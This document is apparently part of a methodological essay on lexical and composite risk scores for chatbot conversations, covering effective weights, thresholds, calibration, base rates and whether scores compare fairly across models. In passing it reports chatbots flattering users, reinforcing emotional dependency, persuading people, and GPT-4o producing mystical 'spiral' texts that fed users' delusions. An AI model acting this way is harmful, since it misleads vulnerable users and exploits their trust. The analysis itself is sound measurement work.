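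In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications get an effective weight of 0.78. If the dean puts all three on the same scale, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, the effective weight of publications falls to 0.23, compared with 0.39 for each of the others. Paruolo and colleagues also examined six published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that the declared importance of the parts often differed a great deal from their actual importance.

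The caps in H(r) make each part's influence depend on the length of the post. A post of 50 words or fewer with one term of each kind reaches both caps, so it scores at least 0.7 before VADER's rating is added. The posts below are invented.

| Post | Terms of each kind | Negative share | H(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 words: "I love my Replika! Had one glitch on Monday, all fine since." | 1 | 0 | 0.700 |
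| 50 words, somewhat unhappy | 1 | 0.15 | 0.745 |
| 200 words, somewhat unhappy | 2 | 0.15 | 0.395 |
| 200 words, as negative as VADER allows | 2 | 1 | 0.650 |

The long post would rank below the cheerful one even if VADER rated all of it as negative. A distressed user who explains at length what happened is therefore at a disadvantage compared with someone who mentions a glitch in passing. Even the phrase "connection error", which counts as both kinds of term, scores 0.7 by itself.

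Among posts of 50 words or fewer with at least one term of each kind, however, negativity is the only part of the score that varies, because both densities are at their caps. Its effective weight in that group is 1, although its stated weight is 0.3. The effective weights for all 976 posts and comments with a score above zero would depend on their lengths, which Vidler and Middleweek do not report.

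In the CoMPASS score, unequal weights come from the grouping. Anthropomorphism has one signal, attachment two and dependency three. Singh and colleagues average the signals within each group and then average the three groups, so the weights are:

- 1/3 for the anthropomorphism signal
- 1/6 for each attachment signal
- 1/9 for each dependency signal

The researchers left out the seventh signal because the judges agreed too little about it. As a result, a one-point rise in accepting human traits counts three times as much as a one-point rise in presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. They give no argument that the first is three times as serious. Giving every signal the same weight would not be neutral either, because dependency would then make up half the total.

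The effective weights differ from the stated ones. Attachment has a stated weight of one third but accounts for 41 per cent of the gap between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring models, because the models vary most on it.

Averaging also treats each step on the 0-to-3 scale as equal, so moving from "maintains a boundary" to "neutral" counts as much as moving from "mildly" to "actively" reinforcing. The main judge gave a 0 to 52.4 per cent of turns, and the other judge to only 8.9 per cent. Both ranked the models in nearly the same order, but the highest average was 7.1 times the lowest with the main judge and 2.4 times with the other. The order is therefore much better supported than any statement about how many times worse one model is than another.

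Shah (2026), in *The Silicon Mirror*, uses hand-set weights in a "sycophancy risk score" that decides when to give a chatbot stricter instructions:

R = min(1, (0.3 × a + 0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.3 × c) × M + B)

Here a is how much the user expects agreement, s is how sceptical the user is, and c is how confidently the user holds a mistaken belief. Each runs from 0 to 1. M is a multiplier for persuasion tactics such as pleading or citing fake research. The software estimates these inputs by matching text patterns in the user's messages. R is therefore a lexical score for the pressure on the chatbot. It doesn't measure whether the chatbot flatters the user, because a chatbot could resist that pressure or flatter a user who applied none.

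The last term, B, depends only on the turn number, n:

B = min(0.15, 0.03 × max(0, n − 3))

B, the term for conversation length, starts at 0.03 on the fourth turn and reaches 0.15 on the eighth, whatever anyone writes. If a user's messages keep the rest of the formula at 0.60, the score rises from 0.60 on turn 3 to 0.75 on turn 8, passing the 0.7 threshold for stricter instructions. With a multiplier of 1, staying for eight turns adds three quarters as much to the score as changing from completely sceptical to completely unsceptical. The main tests had only three turns, so B was always zero and the results provide no evidence for including it, though long conversations may well be riskier.

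Shah chose the weights from pilot observations, acknowledges that different ones could change the results, and has not tested the effect of removing each part. The score also failed to transfer between models. It stayed at about 0.36 in conversations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, too low to trigger the stricter instructions, although that model gave sycophantic answers in 46.0 per cent of the tests without any safeguards. The rate was 14.2 per cent with Shah's system and 8.5 per cent with a fixed instruction to be truthful and no risk score.

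### The case for simple weights

Arbitrary weights may matter less than this suggests. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviewed studies that compared expert judgement with weighted sums of the same information. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcome. The random weights all had the correct sign, and the researchers tested the fitted weights on cases not used to fit them.

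| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat fitted weights on two of the three outcomes. One reason is that different weightings of the same parts tend to give similar totals. If X and Y are unrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80. Another reason is that fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Dawes says fitting needs at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor. The data on grades had 90 students and 10 predictors, or 9 students per predictor. Fitted weights won on the psychiatric data, which had 861 patients and 11 predictors,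 or about 78 patients per predictor.

Dawes's argument for simple weights is a strong defence of simple chatbot scores. Logs from 19 people are too few to fit reliable weights for Moore and colleagues' 28 codes. Dawes recommends simple weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, as long as experts know which predictors matter and whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome.

Dawes's result depends mostly on that condition. His predictors included exam results, earlier grades and ratings by fellow students, which have an obvious connection with academic success. Lexical markers often have no such connection with the risk being scored, as Zeng and colleagues' profanity matches and Sehgal and colleagues' word rates showed.

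Each predictor must also have the right sign. Dawes reports that the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments predicted couples' happiness with a correlation of 0.40. Adding the two rates would have predicted it poorly. Once the signs are set, a higher value on each predictor must indicate a higher value of the outcome, whatever the values of the other predictors. "I stand corrected" breaks this rule because its meaning depends on whether the user was right.

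The choice of weights also matters much more when the parts are negatively correlated. If X and Y correlate at −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y is 0.50, compared with 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. H(r) may have this problem. Vidler and Middleweek found that posts containing both intimacy and bug terms had a more positive average VADER score (0.080) than posts with bug terms alone (0.055). They interpret this as users expressing love and pain together, but it could also be partly automatic, since VADER counts words such as "love" as positive. In either case, intimacy language seems to go with lower negativity, yet the formula adds the two as if both indicated harm.

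Dawes's method also requires the analyst to standardise the parts, giving each the same spread, before weighting them equally. Neither H(r) nor the Silicon Mirror score uses standardised parts. A developer could fix this in minutes, but finding valid markers that always point the same way is much harder.

Even when all the conditions hold, the evidence only supports using totals to rank people. A university with 20 places needs to know which applicants are best, and a correlation is a reasonable test of whether the totals rank them well. But a correlation would not show that an applicant with a total of 0.7 is good enough, or that a conversation with a total of 0.7 is dangerous.

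### Varying the weights

When nobody can justify one set of weights, the analyst can try several and report what changes. The OECD recommends also varying the choice of parts, the scaling and the method of combining them, then publishing each country's rank with a range of uncertainty. In its view, the lack of an objective weighting need not invalidate a composite score, provided that the whole process is transparent.

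Developers often report only that two versions of an index correlate highly, which can hide large changes in rank. Ravallion compared the 2010 Human Development Index with an alternative that combined similar components differently. The two correlated at 0.98, but New Zealand fell from 3rd place to 18th and Qatar rose from 38th to 3rd.

The averages that Singh and colleagues publish allow a small test of CoMPASS. The table shows the scores of three models under five weightings, with their ranks among the eight models. A rank of 1 would mean the most reinforcement of attachment. When one group gets half the weight, the other two get a quarter each.

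| Weighting | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third for each group (as published) | 0.821 (2nd) | 0.817 (3rd) | 0.801 (4th) |
| Equal weight for each signal | 0.871 (2nd) | 0.850 (4th) | 0.869 (3rd) |
| Half on anthropomorphism | 0.780 (3rd) | 0.789 (2nd) | 0.738 (4th) |
| Half on attachment | 0.832 (2nd) | 0.824 (4th) | 0.828 (3rd) |
| Dependency only | 0.948 (3rd) | 0.904 (4th) | 0.951 (2nd) |

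Each of these three models changes place at least once, so their published order depends on a choice of weights that nobody has defended. The rest of the ranking is steadier. Under all five weightings, an older Grok model comes first, Anthropic's two Claude models score lowest, and the four Grok and Gemini models stay above the four from OpenAI and Anthropic. A report could reasonably divide the models into these two groups, but not say which model came second.

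A ranking that stays stable when the weights change can still be wrong. If every part of a score rises with the length of a conversation, or with the amount of fiction in it, every weighting will produce much the same order, but that order will reflect length or fiction rather than risk.

Ravallion doubts that mashup indices add much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately. Singh and colleagues publish their three group scores beside the total, and the group scores are more informative than the disputed ranks. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Gemini 3 Flash for accepting that it had human traits (0.547 compared with 0.704) but slightly higher for reinforcing dependency (0.951 compared with 0.904). A developer could act on either finding without deciding how to weight one against the other.

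## Thresholds: where high risk begins

An analyst can rank conversations by composite score without deciding which scores are high. But a company that wants to act on some of those conversations, perhaps by showing a helpline number or asking a member of staff to read the exchange, needs a threshold to turn each score into a yes-or-no decision.

Applying a threshold discards most of the information in the score. A threshold of 0.7 flags conversations that score 0.71 and 0.99 alike, but not one that scores 0.69. On the relational harm score, H(r), a threshold of 0.68 would flag the cheerful 12-word post about a glitch (0.700) but not the 200-word post that VADER rated as entirely negative (0.650), and the list of flags would not show how close the two scores were.

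The loss matters most when there is little data. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, used Perspective to score 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received about 3,700 of them. Two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 made the abuse look five times as common and changed when it seemed to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 gave much the same timeline as a method without a threshold.

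That method adds up probabilities. If 50 tweets each have a 0.2 probability of being toxic, about ten of them should be toxic, although a threshold of 0.5 would count none. This is a better way to estimate how much abuse there is if the scores are real probabilities, but it doesn't help a moderator decide what to do about a particular tweet.

### The costs of false alarms and misses

Lowering a threshold raises recall by catching more of the target cases, but it usually lowers precision because it adds false alarms faster than correct flags. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 conversations involve a user in distress.

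| Threshold | Correct flags | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 155 | 5 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 24 | 6 | 26 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally bad, 0.7 is best because it makes the fewest errors (32). If a miss is ten times as bad, 0.5 has the lowest weighted total, at 40 + 10 × 10 = 140, compared with 205 for 0.3 and 266 for 0.7. If a miss is fifty times as bad, 0.3 is best.

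When the analyst knows the probability p that a conversation involves the harm, a general rule follows. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the conversation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the analyst should flag anything above 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 0.09, and at fifty times it falls to about 0.02. A threshold of 0.7 on a true probability makes sense only if a false alarm is about 2.3 times as bad as a miss (0.7 ÷ 0.3). That might be right for banning people from a forum, but it would be hard to justify for a service that screens for suicide risk.

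The harm from a wrong flag or a missed case depends on how the company responds to flags. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it is a minor annoyance, whereas sending the police to their home could be traumatic. A company could reasonably use a low threshold for showing the number and a much higher one for sending the police, both on the same score. For a missed case, it should count only the harm that acting on a flag would have prevented. If staff take a week to read each flagged conversation, flagging someone in immediate danger may prevent very little harm.

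Any threshold accepts more of one kind of error to reduce the other, and nobody else can check that choice unless the developer discusses how harmful each error is. This is true even though people will disagree about the harms and putting numbers on them is uncomfortable.

### When the target is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if its target is rare enough. The target's *base rate* is how common it is in the population being scored. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

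Suppose a detector has a *sensitivity* (the medical term for recall) of 90 per cent and a *specificity* (the share of people without the signs whom it does not flag) of 95 per cent. Among a million users, 700 show the signs and 999,300 do not. The table compares this detector with one whose specificity is 99.9 per cent.

| | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 630 | 630 |
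| False alarms | 49,965 | 999 |
| All flags | 50,595 | 1,629 |
| Precision | 1.2% | 38.7% |

The first detector wrongly flags only one in 20 people without the signs, but there are so many such people that about 99 per cent of its flags are false. Even if it caught all 700 people with the signs, its precision would rise only to 1.4 per cent.

The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that roughly 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, so 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people. The first detector would flag about 40 million people every week, about half a million of them correctly.

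Flags with low precision can still be useful. Acting on a flag that has a 1.2 per cent chance of being right is worthwhile if a miss is at least 79 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible when the action is a discreet helpline message, but much harder to defend when it means strangers reading tens of millions of private conversations. With the second detector, a miss would need to be only 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

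A specificity of 99.9 per cent is also hard to confirm. In 1,000 conversations without the signs, a developer would expect one false alarm at 99.9 per cent and two at 99.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The developer would have to label roughly ten thousand such conversations to distinguish the two rates with any confidence. Among a million users, the lower specificity would mean about 1,000 extra false alarms.

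OpenAI's estimate has the same problem. Even if no users showed signs of psychosis or mania, a detector with 99.9 per cent specificity would flag 0.1 per cent of them, more than the 0.07 per cent that OpenAI reports. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly affect such figures, and warns that its estimates may change materially. The calculation above doesn't need an exact base rate, though, because the first detector's precision would still be only about 2.5 per cent if the signs were twice as common.

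### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90 per cent chance

The cost rule requires a probability, and most risk scores do not provide one. A score has *probability calibration* when it matches observed frequency, so that about 80 per cent of texts scored 0.8 contain the target. There is no reason to expect this of H(r), because its weights came from the researchers' judgement. Perspective's scores are easier to mistake for probabilities because they run from 0 to 1.

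According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a set of texts that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Hardly any real collection has that balance. Suppose, generously, that a score of 0.9 meant a 90 per cent chance of toxicity in a set of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic texts, and that 1,000 texts received this score. Then 900 of them would be toxic (18 per cent of all the toxic texts) and 100 would not (2 per cent of the non-toxic texts).

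Now suppose that only 1 per cent of 10,000 texts on a real forum are toxic. If the same shares of toxic and non-toxic texts score 0.9 as before, 18 of the 100 toxic texts and 198 of the 9,900 others receive that score. The probability that a text with this score is toxic is 18 ÷ 216, or about 8 per cent. The text and its score are unchanged, but non-toxic texts are now far more common, so more of them receive high scores by mistake.

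The forum's harmless texts might also be easier or harder to recognise than those in the reference set, so calibration needs testing on the texts being scored. To test it on their election tweets, Vidgen and colleagues drew 50 tweets from each 0.05-wide band of Perspective scores and asked five trained annotators to label all 1,000. Going by the annotators' majority vote, a tweet with a score of 0.7 had only about a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

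The researchers then fitted a curve that converts each raw score into a probability. They judged the result by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if annotators called the tweet toxic, 0 if not), so lower is better. On tweets not used in the fitting, the Brier score fell from 0.25 to 0.06. A program that answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25. Much of the improvement may have come simply from lowering the raw scores, since the annotators found few toxic tweets.

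The annotators disagreed about which tweets were toxic. One labelled 12 of the 1,000 tweets toxic and another labelled 103, so even a well-calibrated probability depends on whose judgement it predicts.

Recalibration makes scores easier to interpret but doesn't make the detector better at telling toxic tweets from harmless ones. Vidgen and colleagues also recalibrated a hate speech classifier by Davidson and colleagues, and found that even its highest scores corresponded to a probability of at most 0.4. If false alarms and misses are treated as equally bad, the threshold is a probability of 0.5, so that classifier would never flag anything.

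Calibration can also become outdated. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a list of changes. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. A researcher who kept the same threshold could have mistaken the effect of retraining for a fall in toxicity.

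### Borrowed cut-offs

Researchers often convert Perspective's scores into yes-or-no labels. Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies use ad hoc thresholds such as 0.7 and often don't report them. Another common choice is 0.5, probably because it is the midpoint of the scale. That threshold would be correct for a true probability if false positives and false negatives were equally bad, but Perspective's raw scores are not true probabilities. Perspective's recommended threshold for moderation was 0.8, according to Vidgen and colleagues.

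Some studies do justify their choice of threshold. *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (2020) relies on an earlier check by the same team, which found high precision at 0.7. The paper warns that recall may be low for some kinds of abuse, but shows that its trends hold at other thresholds. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) tuned its threshold to crowd workers' labels for a random sample of tweets, then found the same patterns at 0.6 and 0.7.

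*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) uses a cut-off of 0.82 for Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. The researchers chose the cut-off after annotating posts by hand. With it, 0.8 per cent of US legislators' tweets (24,242) counted as uncivil. The cut-off may suit Detoxify on these posts, but that doesn't justify using it with Perspective, because the two classifiers' scores may not be equivalent.

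Careful tuning still can't rescue a score that measures the wrong thing. Perspective's best F1 of 0.33 for incivility in tweets by members of Congress, from a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), is an example. The formula for F1 is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that both are 0.33. It could also mean that the score flags every uncivil tweet but four in five of its flags are wrong, since 2 × 0.2 × 1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.33. No threshold gave a higher F1, because a threshold only sets where to cut a ranked list. If civil tweets are scattered among the uncivil ones in that list, no cut will separate them.

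Rarity may explain part of the poor result, since F1 tends to fall as the target gets rarer. At most about a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, because otherwise a threshold low enough to flag every tweet would have had an F1 above 0.33. The score is still a poor way to count uncivil tweets, because the counts would contain the same errors.

### Convention, expert judgement and human labels

The simplest way to choose a threshold is to adopt the usual one. VADER's users conventionally call a text positive if its overall sentiment score is 0.05 or higher, negative if it is −0.05 or lower, and neutral in between. Using the same thresholds makes studies easier to compare and prevents researchers from choosing whichever ones give the most exciting result.

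But the convention can be badly wrong in a new setting. In Vidler and Middleweek's data, posts about lost progress, such as wiped memories, have an average VADER score of 0.067, which counts as positive under the convention. A threshold for positive wording is a poor way to tell whether a user is upset about a companion, and it is even less reliable for judging whether the user is at risk.

Experts can take the subject into account when they set a threshold. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sets a "yellow line", an early-warning threshold, for persuasion. In its main experiment, 8,913 people gave an opinion on topics such as nuclear energy, talked to a chatbot that tried to change their mind, and gave their opinion again. The safety score is 1 minus the share of conversations in which the chatbot succeeded. The yellow line is a safety score of 0.4,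 so a model crosses it if it succeeds in more than 60 per cent of conversations.

Only one of the nine models listed, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, crossed the threshold. It succeeded in 63.1 per cent of conversations, and the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 58.3 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 also fell below the threshold, at 57.4 per cent, although it moved opinions by the same average amount as Claude Sonnet 4 (2.36 points on a ten-point scale). A threshold based on average movement would have put both models in the same category.

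The lab justifies 0.4 only by citing its "empirical evaluation", without explaining why 60 per cent is worrying and 58 per cent is not. The same score could also mean something different in another of its experiments, where chatbots tried to change another model's vote on ballot measures. The lab divides the safety score in that experiment by 0.5 to allow for a baseline, so 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 80 per cent.

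The lab's threshold for hazardous biological knowledge is easier to examine. It is the average of four safety values, and each can be challenged separately:

- 39.5 per cent, because human experts score 60.5 per cent on a test of dangerous knowledge and more knowledge counts as less safe
- 20 per cent, from an assumed expert score of 80 per cent on predicting toxic proteins
- 80 per cent, the minimum refusal rate for one set of harmful questions
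- 80 per cent, the minimum refusal rate for a second set

The result is 55 per cent. Shanghai AI Lab calls its biological and chemical thresholds preliminary and says that informative ones would require detailed study of the threats. A rough threshold is more acceptable for persuasion because crossing the yellow line leads to safety reviews and restrictions on particular uses, not an automatic ban.

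Fitting the threshold to human labels gives firmer evidence. Akpinar and colleagues had a person check 644 chatbot replies for the eight risk factors. They used about 70 per cent of the replies to set thresholds and kept the rest for the final test. For each factor, they first applied *Platt calibration*, which fits an S-shaped curve to turn a classifier's raw scores into probabilities, and then chose a threshold using a rule that depended on the system.

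For classifiers working alone, the threshold was the one with the highest F1. This choice implies a particular trade-off between misses and false alarms. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags divided by the number of flags plus the number of true cases. An extra flag with probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. A well-calibrated classifier with a best F1 of 0.74 should therefore flag every case with a probability above 0.37, which treats a miss as 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If its best F1 were 0.50, the threshold would be 0.25 and a miss would count as three times as bad. The relative weight given to a miss thus depends on how good the classifier is and is unrelated to how dangerous the behaviour is.

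The best-performing system is a two-stage cascade in which a simple classifier flags suspicious replies and a model judge then filters out those that don't contain the behaviour. For the first stage, Akpinar and colleagues used the highest threshold that still caught at least 90 per cent of the labelled cases. High recall makes sense there because the judge can remove false alarms but cannot recover replies that the classifier misses. The 90 per cent applies only to the first stage, and recall for the whole cascade was 0.76 on the held-back replies.

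The second stage improved precision. On labelled replies from Moore and colleagues' study of harmed users, 65.6 per cent of the simple classifier's flags were right, compared with 96.6 per cent of the cascade's. On real Replika conversations, the estimates were 38.1 and 76.3 per cent, with wide margins of error. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary use than on the labelled replies, where risky behaviours were unusually common.

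The calibration may not transfer either. On the held-back replies, the simple classifier's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points on average. That error is small for a behaviour with a probability of 60 per cent, but in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations the cascade flagged each risk factor in at most 0.2 per cent of replies. An error of five points would be at least 25 times that rate. Akpinar and colleagues warn developers not to assume that calibration will carry over to a running service.

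### What makes a threshold defensible

Staff have to decide whether to read each conversation, and a written threshold at least lets them treat similar cases alike. Without one, each reviewer would apply a private threshold, which might change with the reviewer's mood or workload. A person just above any threshold is hardly different from a person just below it, but this is equally true of speed limits and pass marks.

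A threshold needs a reason connected to the action it triggers. A developer should be able to explain what happens to a flagged user and roughly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The developer should then measure both errors on conversations from the service, at close to the real base rate, because almost any detector will look precise on a test set where half the users are distressed. Using one threshold for several models requires separate evidence that it suits them all.

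Choosing the threshold before looking at the main results prevents the developer from picking the one that makes the score look best. Also publishing the results at nearby thresholds would show whether a conclusion depends on the exact threshold, as it did for the abuse directed at Ivan Lewis. The developer should repeat the checks whenever the word list, the model or the population of users changes.

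Some decisions can have more than two outcomes. A service might ignore scores below 0.1, show a helpline message between 0.1 and 0.6, and send anything higher to a trained reviewer. If the reviewers can read only 200 conversations a day, the service could send them the 200 with the highest scores. This requires a good ranking but no calibration. The lowest score that reaches a reviewer will change from day to day and does not mark where danger begins. People can read all of a small collection, such as the 976 records with an H(r) above zero, without a threshold.

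## Comparing models with the same word list

Applying a shared threshold to different models, or ranking chatbots by their average scores, is valid only if a given score means the same thing for every model. It may not, even if the program counts every word correctly, because two models can behave alike but use different words.

*Measurement invariance* is the property that equal amounts of the construct give equal expected scores in every group or model compared. A simple equation shows how it can fail:

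score = a + b × construct + error

Here a is the average score for a model that shows none of the behaviour, and b is how much the score rises with each unit of the behaviour. The error is random variation between conversations. The score is invariant if a and b are the same for every model.

Suppose that the construct is flattery, measured from 0 to 1, and that b is 0.5 for both of these invented models:

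| | a | True level of flattery | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20 |

Model B flatters three times as much as model A, but model A gets the higher score, and a threshold of 0.22 would flag only model A. Perhaps model A begins most replies with "Certainly!", which is on the list but isn't flattery. Scoring more conversations would reduce the random error but not the difference in a, which is 0.15 higher for model A. That difference is equivalent to 0.30 on the true scale (0.15 ÷ 0.5), so model B would get the higher score only if its true level exceeded model A's by more than 0.30.

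If only a differs between the models, the analyst can still compare changes in their scores. When b is 0.5 in both, for example, an update that raises the score by 0.05 means 0.1 more flattery in either model. If b differs too, changes aren't comparable either. The same rise would mean 0.1 more flattery in a model where b is 0.5 and 0.25 more in one where b is 0.2. The analyst can't work out a or b from the scores alone, because many combinations of a, b and true level would give the same score.

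### Habitual vocabulary

Chat models differ a great deal in their ordinary choice of words. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five models had written a reply. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and all answered the same prompts. The classifier was right 97.1 per cent of the time on new replies, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. When the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words in each reply, accuracy was still 88.9 per cent, so most of the clues were in the words themselves.

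A much simpler classifier that only added up weighted frequencies of single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5 per cent. A composite lexical score works in the same way, so a badly chosen list could measure which model wrote the text. ChatGPT's characteristic phrases included "certainly" and "overall", and Claude's included "according to" and "based on". A sycophancy score that counted "Certainly!" would have a higher baseline for ChatGPT.

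This doesn't show how far any particular risk lexicon is affected, because the models might differ mainly in harmless words. Some of the differences may also reflect real behaviour. After another language model had paraphrased the replies, the classifier still reached 91.4 per cent accuracy, which suggests that the models differ in what they say as well as how they say it. But equal values of a would be a surprising coincidence, and an analyst who relies on them needs evidence. The same applies to models from one developer. Sun and colleagues distinguished four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 59.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

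Models pick up some of this vocabulary from the text used to train them. When Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one Qwen model, each on replies from a different model, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

Another likely source is *preference learning*, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which replies are better. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, tested this with 42,000 abstracts of biomedical papers from 2012 to 2021:

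1. They gave the first half of each abstract to models from six families and had them write the rest.
2. In each family, they used a base model, which predicts text but has had no training as an assistant, and the assistant made from it.
3. They took a 50-word window from each continuation, and from the human original, and recorded which words it contained.

A word's *Lexical Alignment Score* is the share of the model's windows that contain it minus the share of the human windows that do. A word in 18 per cent of the model's windows and 10 per cent of the human ones scores 0.08. Across the six assistants, "suggest" averaged 0.093 and "furthermore" averaged 0.077.

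A further measure, the *Triangulated Preference Shift*, estimates how much of the overuse arose after the base stage. If H, B and I are the shares of human, base-model and assistant windows containing the word, then:

shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

With shares of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20, the shift is min(0.10, 0.08) − 0.02 = 0.06. The shift for "furthermore" was 0.075, which is nearly all of its overuse. Later training explains much less of the overuse of "suggest", because the base models already overused it.

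The name of the measure is a little too specific, because assistants also go through instruction tuning, which trains them on example answers, and a comparison with base models can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference learning. The results also concern scientific English, not flattery or affection. But a similar method could help estimate *a* for a risk lexicon. The analyst would collect replies in which human readers found none of the behaviour and measure how high each model scored on them.

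### Reply length

Models that use the same listed phrases can score differently because their replies differ in length. Suppose two models each produce one match per reply, a flattering opening phrase, but one writes 50 words per reply and the other writes 200. Their marker densities are 0.02 and 0.005 matches per word, so the model with shorter replies looks four times as flattering.

Recording only whether a reply contains a marker creates the opposite bias. If a listed word turns up by chance about once every 200 words, it will appear in about 39 per cent of 100-word replies and 87 per cent of 400-word replies. Juzek and colleagues used fixed-size windows for this reason.

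The windows were placed at random points in the text, which would not solve the problem of flattering openings. A 50-word window covers all of a 50-word reply, but only one of the 151 possible windows in a 200-word reply includes the first word. Scoring the first 50 words of every reply separately from the rest would work better.

An analyst could also tell every model to write replies of the same length. This makes the densities easier to compare, but most of the difference in style remains. When Sun and colleagues asked four smaller models for one paragraph of at most 100 words, their classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3 to 93.0 per cent. The instruction might also change the behaviour the analyst wants to measure, since ordinary users seldom set such a limit.

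### Markers taken from one model's conversations

A word list can reflect the style of the model whose output suggested the words. In the spring of 2025, some ChatGPT users began posting mystical texts their chatbots had written about "the spiral", "recursion" and the awakening of AI. Most of the reported cases seem to have started with GPT-4o. An analyst who read these posts might well add "spiral" and "recursion" to a list of markers for AI-related delusions.

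The list might work well on GPT-4o's conversations from that period, but another model could endorse a user's belief in a poisoning plot without mentioning spirals. For that model, b would be close to 0, because the score would hardly rise as the replies became more dangerous. A coding assistant would have a high value of a, because recursion is an ordinary programming technique. The words may also be typical of a group of users rather than a model, because some people pasted prompts into other companies' chatbots to recreate the same persona.

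Most of the harmed users' chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected came from GPT-4o, so phrases that are common in them may simply be common in GPT-4o's replies. An analyst could test this by choosing markers from one model's conversations and measuring their precision and recall on another's.

### Different models attract different users

A score that includes users' words can differ between models because the models have different users. Zeng and colleagues compared 24 models, each with at least 2,000 English conversations, using OpenAI's moderation labels for harassment and hate instead of their own word list. The share of conversations with a flagged user message varied 13-fold, from 0.54 per cent for Anthropic's claude-1 to 7.21 per cent for fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model.

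To test whether fastchat-t5-3b provoked its users, Zeng and colleagues separated each user's opening message, written before any model output, from messages that followed a reply. The table shows the share of messages flagged.

| | Lowest model | Highest model | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening messages | 0.20% | 7.03% | 35.8 |
| Messages after a reply | 0.34% | 2.26% | 6.7 |

The ratio for opening messages is uncertain because the lowest rate is based on only six flagged messages and many visitors pasted in the same ready-made prompts. Removing the duplicates lowers the ratio to 15.4, still more than twice the ratio for later messages. Most of the difference between models therefore seems to come from the users rather than the models' replies.

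Hostile visitors may have preferred certain models, or visitors may have adapted their opening messages to the model they chose. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, because they don't show which visitors chose a model and which took part in anonymous comparisons.

Even if a and b are equal and every message is labeled correctly, user selection can make the ranking a poor guide to how the models behave.

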